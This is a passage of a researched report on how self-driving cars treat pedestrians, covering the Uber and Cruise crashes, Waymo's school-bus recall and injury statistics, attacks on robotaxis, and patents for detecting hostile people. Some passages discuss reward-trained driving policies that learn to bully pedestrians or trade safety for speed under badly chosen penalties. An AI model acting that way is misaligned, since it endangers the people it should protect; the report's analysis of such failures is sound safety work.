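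Boredom makes this worse. The board describes automation complacency, in which people monitor an automated system less carefully because it rarely fails. The better the system works, the more likely its supervisor is to miss a failure. According to research the board reviewed, people are consistently poor at this kind of monitoring, so a company can't solve the problem just by telling them to pay attention.

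Uber had a camera pointed at each test driver, but its supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they found 18 test drivers who had broken the rules on phone use, and they retrained nine and fired nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone at Uber had checked recordings of the test driver in the Tempe crash before it happened, though she had received a performance award a few months earlier.

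The board gave the test driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of test drivers and failure to counter their complacency, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. After the crash, Uber went back to two people per car and installed cameras that trigger a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds.

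The NTSB does not decide legal liability. Arizona prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and in 2020 they charged the test driver with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

### A frontal collision recorded as a side collision

Cruise's robotaxi had nobody on board who could take over. In January 2024, Cruise published two investigations by outside firms it had hired (Cruise, 2024). The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined the technical causes. Stanford CIS (2024) describes Exponent as known for working with defendants and notes that the published technical analysis is heavily redacted. The analysis still gives timings and speeds in enough detail to reconstruct most of what the car did.

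The woman had stepped into a crosswalk against a red light and stopped in the lane next to the robotaxi's. Two cars, the robotaxi and a Nissan driven by a human, then entered the junction side by side:

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at about 22 mph |
| −1.2 | She comes off the Nissan |
| −0.8 | She lands face down in the robotaxi's lane |
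| −0.25 | The robotaxi starts to brake and steers slightly to the right |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.8 | The robotaxi stops, then starts to pull forward |
| 3.8 | The wheels register resistance from her body |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel movement triggers an immediate stop |
| 8.8 | The robotaxi comes to a final stop |

#### Before the impact

Cruise's software did much better at first than Uber's had. It detected the woman, labelled her as a pedestrian and tracked her until shortly after the Nissan hit her. It also checked whether her path or the Nissan's was likely to cross the robotaxi's. But it didn't check whether she and the Nissan might collide, so it had no forecast that put her in the robotaxi's lane. In the seconds after the Nissan hit her, the robotaxi sped up from 17.6 to 19.1 mph.

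Exponent concluded that a human driver probably couldn't have avoided the woman, because people take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. It also wrote that the robotaxi might not have been able to avoid her even if it had reacted when the Nissan hit her. The published figures don't seem to support the second conclusion. Exponent calculated that a braking command 0.78 seconds before the robotaxi struck her would have been early enough. When the Nissan hit her, the robotaxi was about 23 m from where it later struck her. With the half-second delay and moderate braking from the kerb example, it would have stopped in about 12 m.

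The redacted parts may contain a reason for Exponent's view. Cruise's statement that its car "unavoidably struck her" goes further than that view, because Exponent lists the car's failure to anticipate her movement into its lane as a contributing factor.

#### After the impact

The software detected the collision, but its estimate of the woman's position was no longer accurate, so it recorded a side collision instead of a frontal one. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop. After a side collision, the software was programmed to move the car to the outermost lane and stop there.

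Pulling over makes sense after a minor collision with another car, since stopping in traffic can cause a second crash, but it is disastrous when someone is under the car. Even if the collision had been the kind the software recorded, the robotaxi would not have needed to move, because it was already in the outermost lane. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software didn't accept its position as a place to stop. The car moved forward again and reached 7.7 mph.

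The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to one of the side cameras the whole time. The software briefly detected her legs but didn't label or track them. Her body was holding back the left rear wheel, and after about two seconds the software stopped the car because it registered the difference between that wheel and the others as a fault, not because it recognised a person.

Exponent found that an attentive human driver would have known there was some kind of impact and wouldn't have driven on without checking. Cruise had remote staff who could see video from its cars. One of them later recalled seeing and hearing the woman hit the car, and another recalled that the car was already pulling over. Fortune (2024) reported that the investigation couldn't establish exactly what they saw that evening.

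In November 2023, Cruise filed a voluntary recall of 950 cars with the federal regulator NHTSA and updated their software. Cruise said the updated software would have kept the car stationary after its first stop. This addresses the dragging, which was the clearest failure, but it doesn't by itself enable a car to predict that a collision in the next lane may throw someone into its path.

### What Cruise told the regulators

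Cruise's first account of the crash was wrong, but the staff who wrote it probably didn't know that. News reports on the first evening blamed the robotaxi for the whole collision and left out the Nissan, whose driver had fled. Cruise had a 14-second video showing the Nissan hitting the woman first, and its managers concentrated on correcting the reports. Shortly after midnight, its press team wrote in a draft note to reporters that the robotaxi "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian".

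At 3:45 a.m. an engineer posted a message to colleagues saying the car had moved again with the woman underneath. By the time Cruise began meeting officials later that day, more than 100 employees had received this information, including some of those who briefed the officials. None of them described the dragging in the first meetings with NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV).

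Cruise planned to show officials a 45-second video of the whole event and let it "speak for itself", according to its outside lawyers, Quinn Emanuel. Connection problems probably kept officials from seeing the video properly in three of the meetings, and the firm couldn't determine conclusively which video the DMV had seen. NHTSA received a copy of the full video within hours. San Francisco's police, fire and transport departments saw it without problems and, according to Cruise employees, discussed the dragging with them. Journalists saw only a clip that ended just before the robotaxi hit the woman, and Cruise didn't correct its public account after learning that the car had dragged her.

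The DMV said it learned about the dragging from another agency. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permit to operate without drivers. The company's relations with the city were already poor. Its robotaxis had drawn complaints since 2022 for getting stranded and interfering with emergency vehicles, according to Smart Cities Dive.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but found no proof that anyone had intended to mislead them. That conclusion deserves some caution because Cruise and GM were the firm's clients, and it interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors but no regulators.

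NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million in September 2024 for leaving the dragging out of its crash reports. Two months later, Cruise admitted in an agreement with the US Department of Justice that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and it agreed to pay $500,000.

After the dragging, Cruise's chief executive resigned, nine executives lost their jobs, and the company laid off 24% of its staff, as Axios reported in *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

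### Did either car treat a person as a threat?

A policy that has learned to treat people as threats responds to them differently than to other objects. Crosato's most selfish car, for instance, accelerated towards pedestrians to keep them on the kerb. A car must recognise a person to behave this way, so it helps to ask what the Uber and Cruise cars would have done if they had recognised the person throughout.

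In Tempe, recognising Herzberg as a pedestrian would probably have helped her. If the software had consistently labelled her a pedestrian, it would have kept her tracking history and could have predicted that she would cross. The label "other" was worse for her because the software then predicted that she would stand still.

Recognizing the victim as a person mattered less in San Francisco. The software's label for the woman was unreliable after she came off the Nissan, but Exponent found that this didn't affect what the car did after hitting her. Cruise's software followed the same rules after a collision with any object that wasn't a vehicle. The software failed to keep track of where she was, and the robotaxi would probably also have dragged a large suitcase if it had lost track of it in the same way.

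Nothing in either record suggests that the car gained anything by moving towards a person or frightening her away. The redactions leave some room for doubt about Cruise's software, and the NTSB doesn't describe how Uber trained its software. But known errors in labels, forecasts, maps and rules explain both collisions, so there's no need to assume that either system had also learned to be hostile.

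The cases are still relevant to policies trained by reward, because designers of reward functions face some of the same choices. With its pause, Uber prioritized avoiding unnecessary hard braking over responding to a possible person. A penalty for hard braking, like the one in the Tartu experiment, can have the same effect. Uber could find its rule and delete it, whereas the developer of a trained policy would have to change the reward and retrain the policy.

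The San Francisco collision also points to a gap in that kind of training. Many simulators end a drive as soon as the car hits someone. A policy trained this way gets no training in what to do next, and it receives no penalty for driving on with a person under the car.

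## Waymo robotaxis at crosswalks, schools and school buses

Uber and Cruise left little public information about which parts of their software were trained on data. Waymo has published more about its training, and its cars carry passengers without a test driver. Its record is therefore the best available evidence of how a partly learned driving system treats pedestrians. The record includes very low injury rates, but also a collision with a child and at least 30 illegal passes of school buses.

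### What Waymo has disclosed about training

*Imitation Is Not Enough*, a 2022 paper by Waymo researchers, combined imitation with reinforcement learning. The researchers trained a policy on more than 100,000 miles of recorded city driving and added a simple reward function that penalised collisions and leaving the road. Imitation alone did well in easy scenes, but the combined policy failed 38% less often in the hardest ones. This was a research project, so it doesn't establish what software the robotaxis ran at the time.

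Waymo's fullest account of its current design is its December 2025 post on "demonstrably safe" AI. In that design, a fast and a slow model help predict what other road users will do, alongside the learned decoder and the separate layer that checks the decoder's paths. Jones (2025), in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, connected the post's timing to recent incidents in which Waymo cars had killed pets.

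Waymo hasn't published the reward function it uses for reinforcement learning in simulation, so nobody outside the company can apply Knox and colleagues' eight checks to it. Waymo also hasn't disclosed the size of the penalty for hitting a pedestrian, how its simulated pedestrians react to the car, or how much of the checking layer engineers wrote by hand. In the incidents below, outsiders usually can't tell whether a learned part or a hand-written rule caused the car's behaviour.

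### Stopping for people who are waiting

In December 2024 the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler reported that Waymo cars had repeatedly failed to stop for him at a marked crosswalk in San Francisco. One person's experience at one crosswalk isn't enough to establish how often the whole fleet yields. A fair test would also count how many human drivers stop there.

A policy could learn this behaviour without anyone intending it. Suppose human drivers stop for 40% of the people who wait at a certain kind of crosswalk. A policy that copies them perfectly will also stop for 40%. As with SHRED's cars, a collision penalty does not train it to stop more often for someone who stays on the kerb, and a penalty for delay may make it stop less often than human drivers do.

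Waymo may have added a penalty for failing to yield, like the one proposed in Tartu, or a rule that overrides the learned policy. Without either, a more assertive car saves time by relying on pedestrians to wait. Some of the simulated cars that planned around people's reactions did this.

### The child in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) reconstructs the collision from a school surveillance camera and the car's own cameras. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school. It turned left and drove north at 17 mph (27 km/h).

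Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane at a stop sign. The girl got out of the last one, walked to the front of it, and crossed quickly behind a Chevrolet Suburban, a tall SUV. The robotaxi braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb. She reported minor injuries and didn't need an ambulance.

Early accounts described the SUV that hid her as double-parked, but the NTSB's account places it in the queue. A line of cars outside a school at drop-off time is also a sign that children may be getting out.

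The car behaved much better after the impact than Cruise's robotaxi had. It stopped in its lane almost immediately and stayed there. A remote worker called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb.

#### Waymo's comparison with a human driver

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says that its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It also says that, according to the company's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so an impact at 14 mph carries (14/6)², or about 5.4, times as much energy as one at 6 mph.

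Waymo didn't name the model, but it was probably NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on the conflict"), the model driver Waymo uses to judge its software. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo simulates emergencies that other road users cause, including pedestrians who appear from behind double-parked vehicles and one who jumps from the back of a truck. New software must do at least as well as NIEON at avoiding both collisions and serious injuries.

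The model sets a high standard in some ways. Its driver is never drunk or distracted, and reacts faster in tests with pedestrians or cyclists than in tests with vehicles. The driver can brake, swerve left or swerve right, and Waymo counts whichever works best. A collision counts as a serious-injury event if the estimated chance of serious injury is at least 10% for most pedestrians, or at least 1.5% for children.

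Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Collision avoidance effectiveness of an automated driving system*, applied the model to 16 dangerous encounters reconstructed from fatal crashes in Arizona. Waymo's software prevented 12 of the collisions and the model driver prevented 10. But the researchers note that the model driver "inherits" whatever the Waymo car was doing before the danger arose, including its speed. The test therefore measures how well a driver escapes a dangerous situation, but not whether a better driver would have avoided it.

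If Waymo used NIEON for Santa Monica, then the attentive human driver in its comparison also approached at 17 mph. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, centres his criticism on this in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* (2026). He argues that the right comparison is a careful driver who adjusts to visible risks, such as a school at drop-off time. He told Axios (*Robot vs. human*, 2026) that such a driver would have slowed down beforehand or taken another route.

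#### What a lower speed would have changed

Waymo's figures are enough to estimate how much the approach speed mattered. Braking at a constant rate b from speed u to speed w takes a distance of

(u² − w²)/(2b)

so the Waymo car used (17² − 6²)/(2b) to slow from 17 to 6 mph. A car that starts at speed v needs v²/(2b) to stop completely. It can stop within the same distance if v² is no more than 17² − 6² = 253, which means a speed of 15.9 mph or less. The braking rate cancels out, and a slower car also covers less ground before its brakes act. If the girl had appeared at the same distance ahead of a Waymo car travelling at 15 mph, the car would probably have stopped before reaching her.

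For the human driver, the result also depends on reaction time. Suppose that the Waymo car took half a second to respond, as in the kerb example, and that both drivers would brake at 8 m/s², close to the limit on a dry road. The girl then appeared about 7 m ahead, and the human in Waymo's model started braking about a quarter of a second later than the car did. The first two rows below come from Waymo, and the others follow from these assumptions:

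| Driver | Approach speed | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo car | 17 mph | Under 6 mph |
| Attentive human | 17 mph | 14 mph |
| Attentive human | 15 mph | 9 mph |
| Attentive human | 12 mph | Stops in time |
| Waymo car | 15 mph | Stops in time |

The software's faster reaction was an advantage. Even approaching at 15 mph, the attentive human would have hit the girl harder than the Waymo car did. But a driver approaching at less than about 14 mph would have done better than the robotaxi, so Waymo's claim depends on an assumption about approach speed that its post doesn't state.

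Waymo's car was not speeding at the point of impact, where the limit was 25 mph, but it had left a 15-mph school zone only about 40 feet (12 m) earlier. At 17 mph, a car covers that distance in 1.6 seconds. The NTSB's preliminary account doesn't give the car's speed inside the zone. No one has published measurements of how fast human drivers usually go on that street at drop-off time, so it's uncertain whether a typical parent would have driven more slowly, though a careful one could have.

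If Waymo's description is right, the car detected the child as soon as the child came into view. Any mistake came earlier, either in predicting how likely a child was to step out from the queue or in how much weight the car gave that chance. Training with simulated children who run out from behind stopped cars could improve the prediction, and a penalty for speed near areas the car can't see into, like Asodia and colleagues', could correct the weight.

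#### The investigations

NHTSA opened an evaluation five days after the collision to investigate whether the car showed appropriate caution given the school, the time of day and the children nearby (NHTSA, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). The agency also plans to examine how the software follows speed limits around schools and what the car did after the impact. The opening document contains no findings of fault.

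The NTSB is investigating separately, and its preliminary account, released on 3 March 2026, doesn't give a probable cause. Santa Monica police said the girl had entered the road outside a crosswalk and away from the crossing guard on duty, according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026). That may affect legal responsibility, but children often cross this way, so a car near a school has to allow for it.

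Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser, has asked Waymo to release its video, which would show what the girl was doing before she emerged. Federal records contain one earlier case in which a Waymo car made contact with a child, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. Two cases are too few to estimate how often Waymo cars make contact with children.

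### Driving past school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because a child hidden behind the bus may be about to cross the road. Waymo cars repeatedly broke this rule in autumn 2025.

The first federal investigation followed an incident in Atlanta, where a Waymo car with no human supervisor on board drove around a stopped bus close to where students were getting off (CBS News, *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). Most of the documented cases come from Austin, Texas, where the school district has cameras on all 519 buses. Cameras make violations much easier to count, so the higher number in Austin doesn't prove that Waymo's cars drove worse there.

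#### A car that calculated it was in the way

Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's software includes features that keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A car that has stopped for a school bus should normally stay stopped, but in some cases the software classified the car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

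The features that avoid blocking buses had not caused this problem before a software release dated 20 August 2025. That release changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions, and the new predictions triggered those features in the wrong situation.

Waymo doesn't say which of these parts were learned. Its other publications suggest that a trained model makes the predictions, while the recall report's wording suggests that engineers designed the response to blocked buses. If so, the fault came from the combination of the two, and testing either part alone might have missed it. Nothing in the explanation suggests that the software treated children as threats. The car moved to get out of the bus's way and, in doing so, drove past the place where children might be crossing.

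#### The fix and what followed

The main events were:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | First event that Waymo later traced to this fault |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens its investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to issue an urgent software fix |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix on all affected cars |
| 5 December | Austin has counted 20 violations and Atlanta six |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 cars |
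| Mid-January 2026 | Austin has counted 24 violations |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the fix worked |

The recall required no garage visits because the cars already had the new software, which prioritized staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of another vehicle's way. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all dated between 25 September and 14 November.

FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026) lists further violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January. The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin* (2026) reports that on 19 December a Waymo car appeared to slow down without stopping completely while an adult and a child were crossing in front of it. Children were visible in seven of the 22 Austin recordings known at that point.

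At least one later violation had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that on 12 January a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. The car then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

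The car stopped correctly, but the human then gave it a wrong answer. Changing the priority of two rules couldn't have prevented this, because the wrong answer removed the car's reason to stay stopped. As in the Katy crash, a system that lets a person overrule it needs protection against that person's mistakes. Waymo could, for example, require a second check before a car passes anything its sensors identify as a possible school bus.

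In early December, the school district also provided seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour session to help Waymo test its software, but two or three more violations followed, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. A short test can miss an occasional failure. If a car wrongly passes one bus in 100, there is a 61% chance that it will make no mistake in 50 encounters. A parking lot also lacks much of what might confuse the software on a real street, such as other drivers passing the bus.

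#### Are human drivers any better?

Waymo says it aims to do better around school buses than human drivers, who often break the rule. Five other vehicles passed the bus in the January incident, and by then Austin had issued more than 7,000 citations, 24 of them (about 0.3%) to Waymo. Comparing Waymo with human drivers requires knowing how often each encountered a stopped bus. If Waymo cars accounted for less than 0.3% of encounters, they were worse than the average driver.

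Koopman writes that the available data suggest Waymo's cars may be about ten times worse than human drivers in these situations, but he doesn't show the calculation. Waymo said it was confident that its cars were better than human drivers. Neither claim comes with enough published data to check it.

Austin's police compared the fleet with individual drivers instead. About 98% of drivers who received one citation in the first semester didn't receive a second. The comparison is unfair because the fleet passes many more buses than a single motorist, but it does show a difference in how people and fleets correct mistakes. A driver who gets a ticket can change her behaviour the next day, while every car in Waymo's fleet has the same fault until engineers find the cause and change the software.

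#### What the 2026 query can establish

NHTSA has opened a new query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents the agency identified happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

This is strong evidence that the fix didn't end the problem, but it doesn't show that the fix had no effect. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the fix was complete, while the period afterwards may be much longer. If there were 10 incidents in those two months and 15 in the following twelve, most would have happened after the fix even though the monthly rate had fallen by 75%. The real numbers aren't public, and Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026)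 reports that the agency's filing marks the total as confidential.

Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. That record is limited evidence of improvement because the period includes the summer holidays. Police also need camera footage or a witness to issue a citation, and they may choose not to issue one, so the absence of citations doesn't prove that every car stopped.

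#### Fixing a rule while the cars keep driving

Waymo took 38 days from the first known event to decide on the fix, and another 18 to finish installing it. Installation was fast by the standards of ordinary recalls. Finding all the causes was harder, since some later violations may have been unrelated to the fault Waymo repaired.

On 20 November, the Austin school district demanded that Waymo stop operating while the district's buses were running, from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., until the company could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused, although this remedy didn't depend on finding the cause.

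Stopping service at those hours would have lost Waymo rides, and some passengers would have travelled with human drivers who also pass buses illegally. But it would have immediately ended the risk posed by Waymo's own cars. A narrower restriction might also have worked, such as keeping the cars off streets with bus stops at those times. When a fleet repeatedly breaks a rule that protects children, limiting where and when it drives is safer than assuming the first fix will fully work.

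### How often Waymo cars injure pedestrians

The injury figures are much more favourable to Waymo. Quartz (2026) reported in July that, over more than 220 million miles in five cities through March, Waymo's cars had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had on comparable roads. They also had 94% fewer crashes of any kind that caused serious or fatal injuries. According to Quartz, the research has been peer reviewed and includes a collaboration with the reinsurer Swiss Re.

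The method is to estimate how many crashes average human drivers would have over the same distance in the same areas, then compare that with Waymo's own count, regardless of fault. Waymo's safety page gives an earlier result of 92% fewer pedestrian injury crashes, or 48 fewer. These figures imply about 52 crashes for human drivers and about four for Waymo. The company's claim of "12 times fewer" also comes from the 92% reduction, since 1/0.08 is 12.5.

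Chance could have considerably affected a count as small as four. Under the usual statistical assumption for rare, independent events, the 95% confidence interval for the true average is about 1.1 to 10.2 crashes, or roughly 80% to 98% fewer than the 52 expected. The real uncertainty is larger because this calculation treats the human estimate as exact. Even so, random variation alone is very unlikely to explain the gap. The page's labels are inconsistent about the dates and mileage, so the ratio is more reliable than any rate per mile calculated from the page.

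An earlier peer-reviewed paper, accepted by *Traffic Injury Prevention*, compared Waymo with human drivers in 11 types of crash, according to Waymo's *New Study*. Electrek's *Waymo says its robotaxis are up to 25x safer for pedestrians* (2025) reported an 82% reduction in injury crashes with cyclists and motorcyclists, but noted that some results for rarer types of crash weren't statistically significant. A low overall crash rate therefore can't show that the cars are safer in every situation, such as around schools.

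The average for human drivers includes drunk, tired and distracted people, who cause a disproportionate share of crashes, so a car can be much safer than average without being as careful as a sober, attentive person. Analysts cited by Quartz point out that Waymo drives only on city roads it has already mapped. Waymo's own researchers have produced much of the evidence, although the company has to report its crashes to federal authorities.

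None of these objections eliminates the large difference in pedestrian injuries, but they limit what it can show about the driving policy. A car may hit fewer people because of better sensors, faster reactions, lower speeds or a more cautious policy, and the injury rate doesn't distinguish between these causes. As with Crosato's simulated cars, the rate also leaves out encounters in which nobody gets hurt, such as when a pedestrian waits on the kerb because a Waymo car won't stop, or a child reaches the pavement just before a Waymo car passes her school bus.

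## People who block or attack driverless cars

Some people who step in front of a driverless car want to stop it, damage it or frighten the passengers, and a car that judged them to be threats would be right. In the documented cases, though, Waymo's cars stopped and waited, as they do for anyone who comes close. This keeps the car from running anyone over, but it can also leave a passenger stuck with an attacker for several minutes. As in Waymo's other incidents, outsiders can't tell whether a learned part of the software or a hand-written rule keeps the car still.

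### Burned and vandalised cars

During Lunar New Year celebrations in February 2024, a crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown surrounded a Waymo car, smashed its windows and set it on fire by throwing a firework inside, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxi vandalized, set ablaze in San Francisco’s Chinatown* (2024). The Washington Times (2024) reported that the car was empty and had stopped in traffic when the attack began.

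Five Waymo cars burned in Los Angeles on 8 June 2025 during protests against immigration raids, according to CBS News' *Waymo suspends car service in downtown Los Angeles* (2025). A company spokesman told Fortune (2025) that the passengers had got out before the vandalism. Waymo then removed its cars from downtown and temporarily blocked them from driving there, 404 Media (2025) reported. Keeping a fleet out of an area doesn't require software to judge anyone's intentions, but it doesn't help a car that a crowd has already surrounded.

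Smaller attacks have continued. In July 2026 a man climbed onto a stopped Waymo at a busy Los Angeles junction and tore pieces off its lidar, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Shirtless man arrested after police say he climbed, vandalized a Waymo* (2026). Drivers steered around the car until police arrested him.

### Passengers who couldn't leave

The problem is more serious when someone is inside the car. Griffith's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* describes a January 2026 attack in San Francisco on a Waymo carrying Doug Fulop and two other passengers. A man crossed in front of the car, doubled back, punched the windows and tried to lift the vehicle. He shouted that he wanted to kill them for giving money to a robot.

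The passengers called the police and Waymo's support line. Waymo told the passengers that it wouldn't direct the car away while someone was standing nearby, and that they would be fine with the doors locked. After about six minutes, bystanders cheering the man on distracted him. He moved away from the car, and it drove off.

A second attack, on 9 May 2026, did more damage. Sherman Watson's Waymo was at a traffic light in San Francisco when one of two men grabbed its bumper, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599* (2026). The car did not move while the men climbed on it and smashed its windows, and remote staff declined Watson's request to move it. He reported a possible cut from the glass and said he had feared for his life. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, adds that the attack lasted about ten minutes and that Watson couldn't sound the horn.

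Other passengers have had less violent encounters. In 2024 two men stood in front of Amina Green's Waymo and harassed her for a few minutes. The car's screen displayed a message that help was coming. Waymo told KQED that its support staff help riders during such encounters and coordinate with the police. It called them "exceedingly rare" and said it provided about 100,000 rides a week at the time. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 853* describes another case that year, in which someone blocked the sensors of a car carrying two passengers. Support staff reportedly advised them to stay in the vehicle.

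Waymo's remote workers can direct a car in some circumstances, as one did after the collision in Santa Monica, so their refusal to move Fulop's car seems to reflect a company policy about people nearby rather than an inability to move it. A person behind the wheel has more options. In July 2022 a crowd jumped onto a Waymo that an employee was driving manually, and the employee eventually got it out safely, according to InsideEVs' *Pedestrians Attack Waymo Self-Driving Cars In Arizona, California*.

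### Crowds that keep a car waiting

People can also stop a robotaxi without hostility. The Autopian's *Waymo Report Suggests Automated Vehicles Are Better At Avoiding Crashes Than Humans* describes one that stayed stopped at a green light because pedestrians kept crossing in front of it. A human driver might have crept forward until the pedestrians made room. The article attributes the pedestrians' confidence to the car's timid driving, an effect that Millard-Ball's crossing game predicts.

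A car that waits for a clear gap can get stuck even if nobody knows how it behaves. Suppose that people step out at random moments, on average λ times per second, and that the car needs T seconds without anyone stepping out. Its average wait for such a gap to begin is

(e^(λT) − λT − 1)/λ

If T is 6 seconds and someone steps out every 3 seconds on average, the wait is about 13 seconds. If someone steps out every 1.5 seconds, it is about 74 seconds, and if someone steps out every second, it is more than six minutes. A dense enough crowd can therefore keep a car waiting through many green lights.

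Something like this may have happened in San Francisco on 4 July 2026. In a letter quoted by Barmann, Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote that Waymo's cars struggled with growing numbers of vehicles and pedestrians and were blocking key streets by the end of the fireworks. Waymo replied that it had successfully served other big events. Lurie did not suggest in the letter that the pedestrians were trying to exploit the cars.

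A case in Denver is better evidence that people learn how the cars behave. A man there has trapped Waymo cars behind traffic cones and thrown eggs at them more than 30 times, according to Police1's *Man has trapped Waymos in cones and egged them 30+ times* (2026). He can do this because the cars reliably stay put. Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* reports that the attacks began when Waymo launched its service there in September 2026, and that police weren't sure they could charge him with a crime.

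Osório and Pinto, in *Information, uncertainty and the manipulability of artificial intelligence autonomous vehicles systems*, argue that malicious people may have an incentive to manipulate a car if they know exactly how it makes decisions, and conclude that some uncertainty is necessary. But if people aren't sure a car will stop for them, everyone who needs to cross the road has reason to be afraid, including the great majority who don't want to manipulate it.

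### Patents for detecting hostile people

A car could in principle treat attackers differently if its software could recognise them. Reports of the attacks described above mention only that people were close to the car or in its way, not that the software assessed their intentions.

The nearest example from an operator involves passengers. Michigan Public (2026) reported that, according to police in San Mateo, California, Waymo's systems detected two 15-year-olds allegedly drinking and shooting toy guns from a car. The detection triggered a safety response, after which the company disabled the car and called the police. The report doesn't explain how the detection worked, and it isn't evidence that Waymo's driving policy classifies pedestrians as hostile.

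Companies have described such classifiers in patents. *Malicious Event Detection For Autonomous Vehicles* (Hammoud, 2022), an application from the self-driving truck company TuSimple, proposes software that looks for several unusual events within a short time, such as other vehicles forcing the truck to slow down or pull over. The software compares these events with a list of expected ones and estimates the probability of an attack. If the probability is above a set threshold, the software can alert the police, have the horn sounded remotely or let an operator speak to the people involved. If it is below the threshold, the software can add the events to the expected list. Attackers who started with mild interference might therefore train the software to classify their behavior as normal.

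The General Motors patent *Responses to vulnerable road user's adversarial behavior* (Khamis, Tong and Burns, 2025) describes software that sorts pedestrians into no, low or high risk of "adversarial behavior". The software takes into account whether the car has the right of way and how long the person takes to cross, and it compares gestures and sounds with known hostile patterns. AutoGuide's *General Motors Wants To Stop People Being Mean To Autonomous Vehicles* notes that the filing's examples include rude gestures and verbal provocations.

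These signs could easily mislead a classifier. Someone with a walking frame may still be in the road when the light changes, and a person who shouts near a car may be calling to a child. Someone who makes a rude gesture at a robotaxi may not intend to touch it.

The responses in *Responses to vulnerable road user's adversarial behavior* are fairly restrained. The car gives a low-risk person a visual or audible warning, and if the behaviour continues, it backs away or takes another route. It reports a high-risk person's behaviour to the authorities or an assistance service. If that doesn't help, it can back away, change its route, or transfer control to a suitable passenger or a remote driver. None of the 20 claims has the car push forward through people.

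A patent's owner doesn't have to build the invention, so a patent isn't evidence that anyone uses it. GM received this one in August 2025, eight months after it stopped funding its robotaxi business.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even an accurate detector would mostly flag harmless people if attacks are rare. Suppose one encounter in 100,000 is an attack, and a detector catches every attack but also flags one harmless person in 1,000. In 100,000 encounters, it would flag one attacker and about 100 harmless people.

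In general, the share of flagged people who are attackers is

as / (as + (1 − a)f)

where a is the share of encounters that are attacks, s is the share of attacks the detector catches, and f is the share of harmless people it flags. For half the alarms to be correct in this example, f would have to fall from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000.

Suppose the car pushes forward whenever the detector flags someone, and one push in 50 injures the person in front. In 10 million encounters there are 100 attacks and about 10,000 false alarms. The car would injure about 200 harmless people and two attackers to get away from 100 attacks, many of which would have ended without hurting a passenger. Waymo's fleet would have 10 million encounters in about two and a half weeks, assuming one encounter per mile and the 4 million miles a week that Stumpf gives. These rates are invented, and real attacks may be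 much rarer, which would make the proportion of false alarms even higher.

Waiting before reacting helps, and the GM patent includes time thresholds for this purpose. If 90% of attackers but only 1% of falsely flagged people are still there a minute later, 90 attackers and 100 harmless people remain from the 10 million encounters, so about half the remaining alarms are correct. But the harmless people who remain may include a police officer directing traffic or someone who has fallen. Pushing forward would be especially dangerous for the person who has fallen.

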